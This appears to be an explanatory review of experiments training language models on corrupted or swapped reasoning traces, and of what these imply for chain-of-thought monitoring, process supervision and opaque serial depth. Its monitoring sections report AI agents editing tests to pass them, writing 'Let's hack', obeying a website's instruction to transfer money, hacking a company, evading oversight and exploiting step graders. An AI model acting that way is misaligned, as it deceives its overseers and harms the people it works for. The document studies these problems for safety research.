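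The experiments used three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, elementary science and simple physical comparisons. One question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster. A teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each training question with its correct answer and wrote a short rationale. For the baseball question, the rationale was that bodybuilders typically have more strength. Three small student models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, then trained on the answers, with the rationale placed before the answer, placed after it or left out.

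A student that gives its answer first can stop there, because text after the answer can't affect it. Any benefit must therefore come from what the student learned in training. The scores below are averages over the three students.

| Training examples | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
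| Answer, then rationale | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to it | 67.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |

All three students did better on all three datasets when the rationale came after the answer. Even when its tokens were shuffled, the students kept about 86% of the gain over answer-only training. Putting the same shuffled tokens before the answer lowered accuracy sharply, to 32.9% on QuaRel. Guessing would score 50% there because each question has two options, so the low score suggests that many outputs contained no usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this happen when they replaced most of the rationale with a mask token instead of shuffling it. Students trained to write these masked rationales before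 the answer often kept producing mask tokens until they reached the length limit.

The 15 key tokens were those that most influenced the answer of a GPT-2 model trained to write its rationale before its answer. They worked at least as well as whole rationales, which average 36 tokens. Words that were only close in meaning to the answer did not help. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the extra tokens must connect the question with the answer but need not form coherent sentences.

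Repetition might explain some of the high accuracy. A typical rationale begins by restating the answer, as in "The answer is B because", and so do the key tokens in the printed example, but the similar words omit it. Students trained on rationales may therefore have improved partly because they were trained on the answer twice. A run that repeated only the answer would measure the size of this effect.

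Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 just needed more tokens before answering. They put a fixed number of identical placeholder tokens before the answer, and accuracy rose, sometimes substantially. It levelled off at about 11 tokens, declined as more were added, and never reached the accuracy with real rationales. Extra computation can therefore explain part of the gain from rationales in this experiment, but not all of it.

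These questions depend more on associations, such as the one between bodybuilders and strength, than on calculation. A model that answers first can't use written intermediate results, so the advantage would probably disappear on long arithmetic problems. The experiment also gives little evidence that training on swapped traces works in the same way, because nothing in a swapped trace connects the question with its answer.

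### Which explanations fit which experiments

The next table compares the explanations with the main results. "No sign" means a comparison in the experiment could have supported the explanation but didn't.

| Experiment | No trace needed | Room to compute | Information left | Existing ability | Useful lesson | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, random weights, swapped traces | No | Possible | No | No | Possible | No |
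| Mazes, pretrained Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | Yes | No sign | No | Likely | No sign | Likely |
| iGSM, random weights, swapped traces | On short problems | No sign | No | No | No sign | No |
| iGSM, 30% of sentences scrambled | On short problems | No sign | Yes | No | Possible | No |
| Competition mathematics, 70% of digits random | No | No sign | Yes | Likely | Possible | No |
| Teacher traces with wrong answers | Untested | Untested | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
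| Questions about simultaneous events, every step wrong | Yes | No sign | Unlikely | Possible | No sign | Likely |
| Eight false sums, then GRPO | Untested | Untested | No | Likely | Unlikely | Yes |
| 3SUM with dots | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rationale after the answer | No | No | No | Possible | Yes | No |

Learning the answer format can't explain why training on traces beats answer-only training, because answer-only examples teach the format too. This rules out the format explanation for the maze solvers and for Li and colleagues' student model, which scored lower when they deleted the traces from its training examples but kept the solutions.

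Two explanations fit the 3SUM result because the model needed both the dots and, during training, some real traces.

### Why swapped traces help in mazes but not in school mathematics

Training on swapped traces instead of answers alone raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, but lowered it on iGSM from 87.6% to 81.7%. Both sets of models started from random weights, and neither set's traces contained anything about the problem. The effects must have differed because of what the answer-only models had failed to learn.

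Answer-only training seems to teach maze paths badly, which left room for traces swapped between problems to improve accuracy. In school mathematics, answer-only training already worked on short problems, and long problems need intermediate results that irrelevant text can't store.

The form of the answer probably makes the maze result look more dramatic. A school problem has a single number as its answer, while a maze solution is a long list of squares, and one wrong turn spoils it. If a solution takes n choices and the model makes each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, then

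$$P(\text{maze solved}) = q^n$$

If a maze requires 50 choices, a model that gets each one right 95.5% of the time solves 10% of mazes, and a model that gets each one right 99.63% of the time solves 83%. Raising accuracy per choice by about four points therefore raises the share of mazes solved by 73 points.

Valmeekam and colleagues' other maze types allow a rough check of the formula. On DFS mazes, which have long corridors, the model trained on swapped Wilson traces scored 52.6%. Under the formula, that score corresponds to about 3.5 times as many choices as in a Wilson maze. The answer-only model's accuracy should then fall from 10% to 0.03%, and it solved none of the 1,000 DFS mazes. The fit is worse on Kruskal mazes, where the formula predicts 13% for the answer-only model, which scored 6.9%.

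None of this explains why irrelevant logs improve the choices at all. One possibility is that training on any maze's log teaches a model which squares are adjacent and how to keep track of distances, both of which would help it write a path. The log need not match the maze, because a model can predict much of an A\* log, such as the distances and the next square to explore, from the earlier part of the log alone.

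This would also explain why swapped logs didn't help Qwen3-8B, since a pretrained model can already work with coordinates. In iGSM, a swapped trace could also teach arithmetic modulo 23, but the training problems already do that. About a quarter of them need only one or two operations, so their answers alone teach the basic steps. Puduppully and colleagues' models also saw about a hundred times as many different problems as the maze solvers saw mazes. With so many easy examples, the answer-only model had much less to gain from swapped traces.

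The other possibility is that the maze solver does useful computation at the log's token positions. A maze log often runs to thousands of tokens, compared with a few sentences for a short school problem, so it provides far more positions for computation. The description of the maze already provides many, since a Wilson maze has 451 wall squares and each takes at least two tokens. But positions early in the description can't use walls listed later, while every position in the log can use the whole maze. One reason to doubt this explanation is that Pfau and colleagues' small model couldn't learn to use dots without training on real traces, and a maze solver trained on swapped logs never sees a log that matches its maze.

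The training settings might also explain the low baseline. Valmeekam and colleagues trained all their models from random weights with the same settings, including a learning rate of 2.2758 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1528. Such specific values look like they came from an automated search. If that search used models trained with traces, the settings may be poorly suited to answer-only training. A separate search and a longer training run for the answer-only model would show how much of the 73-point gap remains.

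### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four changes to the maze experiment would help to show whether the swapped logs provide room to compute or a useful lesson.

| Change | If logs give room to compute | If predicting logs is a useful lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each log with dots of equal length | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
| Replace each log with unrelated text, such as news articles | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
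| Keep the logs but don't train the model to predict them | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
| Train as before but force an empty log at test time | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |

Neither Valmeekam et al. nor Puduppully et al. report any of these runs. Other researchers have done similar experiments in other settings, with mixed results.

Dots are the most common control. Pfau and colleagues used them on 3SUM, Wadhwa and colleagues used placeholders on multiple-choice questions, and Gandhi and colleagues found that training on placeholder traces before reinforcement learning gave no benefit on Countdown. A drop in accuracy with dots wouldn't settle the maze question by itself, because the network might be able to use the positions but fail to learn how.

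Li and colleagues tested something close to unrelated text. They replaced every step with steps from other problems, and their student model ended up worse than before training. But those steps were still mathematics, just as swapped logs are still about mazes. Ordinary prose would teach the model nothing about the subject and would still vary from one example to the next.

Leaving the log out of the training loss is the cleanest of the four changes, because the model would read the same tokens in the same positions and learn only to predict the solution. The researchers would have to supply a log at test time, since the model wouldn't have learned to write one. Goyal and colleagues trained with pause tokens this way and improved performance on most of their tasks, so extra tokens can help even when the model never has to predict them. But their model was also trained with pauses throughout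 pretraining, and a maze solver would not be.

Forcing an empty log is the easiest test to run, because it needs no new training. The researchers would insert the end-of-log marker immediately and let the model write its path. A low score would be hard to interpret, since the model was not trained on empty logs and might fail for that reason alone. Leaving the log out of some training examples would solve this.

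Su and colleagues trained Dualformer on mazes in this way, with logs that matched the mazes. When they made it skip the log at test time, it still found a shortest path for about 80% of mazes, compared with 30% for their answer-only model. Training on matching logs can therefore improve a network's answers even when it doesn't write a log. Running the same test on a model trained with swapped logs would show whether logs from other mazes also help.

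## What the results mean for supervising and reading model reasoning

Developers and safety researchers read reasoning traces to find out what models are doing, and they disagree about whether the corrupted-trace experiments are a reason to stop. The experiments are good evidence that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace, but much weaker evidence that traces are useless for catching misbehaviour, because a trace with invalid reasoning can still reveal what a model is about to do.

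### The case against reading traces as thoughts

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces raise accuracy and that people can understand many passages in them. But they argue that this apparent meaning may be left over from human-written training text, so nobody should rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer.

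One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote in the middle of a solution, which DeepSeek presented as a moment of insight. A person says "aha" after a change of mind, but the model's next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token to read. Even so, the pass that produced the word could have detected a mistake in an earlier step. Finding out whether it did takes an experiment on the trace or the network, because the wording alone isn't enough evidence.

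Most of their evidence comes from their own group's experiments on mazes and question answering. They also overstate the case by counting Dualformer as a success with "wrong traces". Dualformer's traces have records deleted from a maze log, but the remaining records are still true of that maze. Traces swapped between problems support their argument better.

They also cite a study of how reasoning traces affect readers who can't check the answers themselves, as is often the case in practice. Seeing a trace or a summary of one made participants trust the answer more, whether or not it was right, and they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

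Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want trust to come from checking the solution, preferably with a program or a third party. If traces exist only to help the model, developers could also stop requiring them to look like language. The paper suggests that models might then use vectors that don't correspond to any word, and that requiring readable text can lower accuracy. It gives the example of R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its traces. According to the paper, accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained the model on curated English traces, and nobody measured an improvement in the traces' validity. DeepSeek trained the released R1 further after that stage, so the drop doesn't show how readability affected the finished model's accuracy.

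Other researchers express some of the same doubts in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. William Merrill, who worked on the dots experiments, says that nothing guarantees that a trace is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic thinks reinforcement learning is unlikely to encourage models to write faithful traces. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that reasoning models work better, but that their text isn't necessarily faithful and much of it can be removed.

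Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the critical research, in particular a 2025 Apple paper, whose results he attributes to a quirk of now-obsolete models. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and pointed to the trace the company released with its solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. The released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Mathematicians can check the proof without the summary or the original trace, so this case fits the advice to verify solutions, but it doesn't show whether that trace was faithful.

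### The case for monitoring

Checking the answer isn't enough when the danger lies in how a model reached it. Suppose a programming agent is asked to fix a program so it passes its tests, but edits the tests instead. A checker that only runs the tests would approve the result. A reader can catch this if the trace includes the plan to edit the tests, even when the rest of the trace is full of arithmetic mistakes. But a trace with a flawless derivation may leave out that the model found the answer in a file it wasn't supposed to open.

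Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, make the best-known case for this use of traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They propose automated monitors that flag suspicious traces so that developers can block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. Models caught cheating in tests have written things like "Let's hack", and one explained a payment with "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

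According to Korbak and colleagues, a trace may also reveal things that an answer doesn't, because developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless. A pure outcome reward doesn't score the trace itself, so training puts less pressure on the model to keep signs of bad intentions out of it.

A monitor can be useful even if traces are incomplete and it isn't reliable on every one. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 tasks, and a monitor flags 60 of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then have about 1,060 tasks to check, and about one in 18 is a real case, compared with one in 1,000 across all tasks. But the monitor misses the other 40 cases, so the rate of misbehaviour among unflagged tasks is still 0.04%, compared with 0.1% across all tasks. Korbak and colleagues likewise say that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model could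 have managed without writing out its reasoning.

After AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to help reconstruct what had happened, according to Tech Brew. Puduppully and colleagues summarise one investigation in which the traces appeared to show agents coordinating and recruiting others into risky experiments. They warn that such readings assume a reliable link between what an agent writes and how it decides. In their experiments, trace validity fell on problems longer than those in training, even though the models had no incentive to hide anything. They don't dispute that monitoring can work with imperfect traces, and they didn't test a monitor.

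Whether a trace is informative enough is something researchers can measure. Guan and colleagues developed three kinds of test for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which appeared at the same 2026 conference as the position paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe them:

| Test | What a reader of the trace has to work out |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether the researchers changed the prompt in a particular way |
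| Process | Which reasoning steps led the model to a correct answer |
| Outcome property | Whether the response has a certain property |

None of these tests requires every step to be valid. A maze solver trained on swapped traces should still do badly on the first two, because its traces contain nothing about the maze it is solving. Its accuracy wouldn't show this, which is a good reason to measure monitorability separately.

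*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that takes fewer resources, in which a language model grades traces for legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the trace, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in it. A short summary can score well on legibility but badly on coverage, and the long R1 traces that people found tiring to read may do the opposite.

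### Problems too long to solve without writing

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down its reasoning. It may have a tendency to do so, learned from human text, or it may need to, because the problem takes more sequential steps than the network can perform before it writes a token. The second reason is more reassuring, since a model can't avoid that need just by writing less.

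Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this argument measurable with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a system can run between one readable point and the next. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Its depth is

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

where C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function f, and P is a path through it from input to output. Operations that can run side by side count once. Consider a unit that multiplies four inputs by four weights, adds the products and applies a threshold. The multiplications take one step, the additions two (two pairs, then their sums) and the threshold one, so the depth is four.

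Finding the best circuit is usually impossible, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the limit is

$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

for a text of T tokens, or 4,490 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds only eight operations, which is why a row of dots does so little for sequential reasoning. By contrast, 1,000 written tokens extend the longest possible chain to about 4.5 million operations, and it goes through readable text every few thousand.

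These are elementary operations such as additions, and a single step of human-like reasoning might take hundreds of them. The limit therefore doesn't say which real tasks require writing. It's more useful for comparing designs:

| Design | How opaque depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | With the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
| Recurrent network, which passes vectors from token to token | With the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
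| Transformer that feeds its own vectors back in place of written tokens | With the number of layers times the number of unwritten steps |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | Without limit |
| Text diffusion model, which revises a whole text repeatedly | With one pass of the network, if people can read each draft |

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training to decide which points count as readable. Tokens count if the model first learned to produce them from material people can understand, and if the developers neither added a new kind of output nor converted the tokens into a code for something else. Under this rule, opaque serial depth has grown slowly in recent open-weight models, mostly along with the number of layers. Designs that reason in vectors could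 increase it enormously.

OpenAI's Astra model has raised doubts about the argument. In September 2026, press reports claimed that it uses recurrent depth, meaning that it runs its internal vectors through some of the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. Tech Brew describes the reported use as limited, and Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper on monitorability.

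If both statements are right, most of this new ability comes from better use of roughly the same depth, and GPT-4 must have been far below the limit of what its depth allowed. Models can therefore learn to solve harder and harder problems without writing out their reasoning, even if nobody changes their design, and fewer dangerous tasks will require written reasoning.

### What corrupted traces show about this argument

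The necessity argument applies only to problems too long for a single pass, so high accuracy after training on irrelevant traces doesn't refute it. In the school mathematics experiments, models trained on swapped traces did well on short problems but no better than guessing on the longest ones, as expected if the argument is correct. The dots experiments don't refute it either, because they used a puzzle whose parts can be solved in parallel.

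The maze solvers didn't have to plan the whole route in a single pass, even though the logs they wrote first were useless. They wrote the path one square at a time, and each square became part of the input for the next. The path itself is a readable record of progress, so their success on long paths is less of a counterexample than it looks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Time-for-Accuracy* that longer traces help mainly when the extra text lets the model do more useful computation in sequence.

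The experiments do expose a weakness in the next step of the argument, which is that people can read what the model must write. Models trained on traces with a scrambled opening did far better on long problems than models without traces, and they probably took numbers from text that nobody could follow. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They believe people can by default understand the traces of current models, because pretraining gives models a strong habit of using words as people do. But they warn that this may not last, especially if developers greatly scale up reinforcement learning with outcome rewards.

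Fine-tuning on corrupted traces can also break the habit. Li and colleagues needed only a few thousand examples to make a large pretrained model write steps in random order. Opaque depth, Sheffield and colleagues' measure, wouldn't change as a result, because it deliberately ignores fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A low opaque depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through the tokens, but it takes a separate test to show whether people can understand them.

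Developers are unlikely to fine-tune a product on scrambled text, so these experiments provide little evidence about how often the habit breaks in practice. Unplanned drift is the more realistic danger. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI can rely on monitoring less and less. One reason is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The others are that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing. TNW (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor when it tried to evade oversight.

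### Why step feedback can still help

Process supervision aims to get more answers right and to produce steps that people can trust. These two aims are easy to confuse.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, provided the classic evidence for the first. At OpenAI, they had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems, and trained a grader based on GPT-4 to predict the labels. The grader gives each step a probability of being correct, and multiplies them to score the whole solution:

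$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The step grader scores a solution by multiplying its ratings of the steps, so ten steps at 98% give a score of 82%, but if one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 25%. It scored many generated solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 newer questions in mathematics and science, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

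The two graders had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison with identical ones. Step labels still worked better. Because the researchers never used a grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, the experiment shows that step feedback is good for choosing between solutions, but not that it makes a model reason better.

Lightman and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues that measured right answers and sound reasoning separately. On school mathematics, step feedback and answer feedback led to about the same share of right answers, but step feedback reduced the number of right answers that came from wrong reasoning, a benefit that accuracy alone would not have shown.

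Step feedback may be useful even if accuracy doesn't require valid steps. One reason is that it may improve the steps, which matters to anyone who has to read them.

Step feedback can also make learning more efficient. For a 20-step solution, an answer label only shows whether something went wrong, which is at most one bit of information. The position of the first mistake has 21 possible values, counting "no mistake", so it can carry up to 4.4 bits. Without this information, a model might reach the same accuracy but need many more attempts.

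The corrupted-trace experiments changed the examples that a model imitates. They didn't test step feedback, which scores the model's own attempts. In these experiments, correct traces also helped a great deal on longer problems, where step feedback would be most valuable.

Recent work is mixed on whether supervising steps improves accuracy. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from answers is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. It suggests that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms. But a polynomial factor can still be large. A quadratic one, for example, would be 10,000 for 100 steps. The theorem also concerns how much reward a model can earn, not whether people can trust its steps.

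*VeriGate* (2026) points out that learned step graders can be biased and that models can exploit them. It looks for ways to add their scores to an answer check without losing the check's reliability. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can also make training unstable and traces needlessly long.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid the cost of step labels by training a grader to judge both the steps and the final answer, but rewarding it only for judging the answer correctly. The grader should learn to judge steps well if their validity helps it predict whether the answer is correct. Validity would help with Puduppully and colleagues' model trained on correct traces, because its answers were right far more often after valid traces. It can't help with models trained on swapped traces, because none of their traces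 are valid.

### Three policies and their costs

Developers can leave the trace alone and write a separate explanation for users, reward valid steps, or train the model to write traces that people and monitors can use.

| Policy | Main attraction | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free trace, separate explanation | No direct reward for hiding anything in the trace | Traces may become unreadable, and explanations raise trust in wrong answers |
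| Reward for valid steps | Shows where reasoning fails and reduces lucky answers | Expensive labels, graders that models can exploit, and pressure on the trace |
| Training for legible or informative traces | Better monitoring | A drop in accuracy for R1-Zero, and possible false confidence |

People on opposite sides of the dispute favour the first policy. Kambhampati and colleagues would leave the trace free because its meaning doesn't matter to users, while OpenAI leaves it free so that it stays informative. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model mainly because showing them would have created pressure to make them look good. The two positions differ on whether models should reason in vectors that aren't words. Kambhampati and colleagues would allow this, but it would leave a monitor with nothing to read.

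Even a trace that nobody scores comes under indirect pressure from training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. For example, developers may accidentally let traces leak into the grading, or the same network may write both the trace and the answer, so that training on the answer also changes the trace. The paper itself adds badly specified rewards to the list. The separate explanation can be clear and persuasive without being accurate. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, readers rated a set of explanations highly even though it included a faulty one.

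Rewarding valid steps makes the most sense where a program can check them, as in a maze search. Elsewhere, the grader is another model or a person, and the trained model may learn to write steps that satisfy the grader while reaching its decisions another way. Korbak and colleagues worry about this, but they would accept a small loss of monitorability if step feedback made a model much better behaved.

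The third policy can take quite different forms. Rewriting training traces to make them shorter or tidier usually made student models learn less. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead train a model directly to make its traces more informative. Their objective is the mutual information between the trace Z and the output Y:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If a model answers a question with 15 half the time and 12 half the time, its answer has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between the trace and the answer is one bit if the trace always predicts the answer, and zero if the answer doesn't depend on the trace. It should be zero for a model that ignores the content of its swapped traces.

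This training restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose traces had become less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose traces hadn't degraded. This is the best evidence so far that developers can improve traces after the fact as well as protect them.

However, the formula doesn't measure whether people can understand the trace. A model could raise its score by writing in a private code that perfectly determines the answer, and a monitor trained on that code might learn to read it. Developers who use such an objective would still need tests like those Guan and colleagues propose, in which people or independent models answer questions from the trace.
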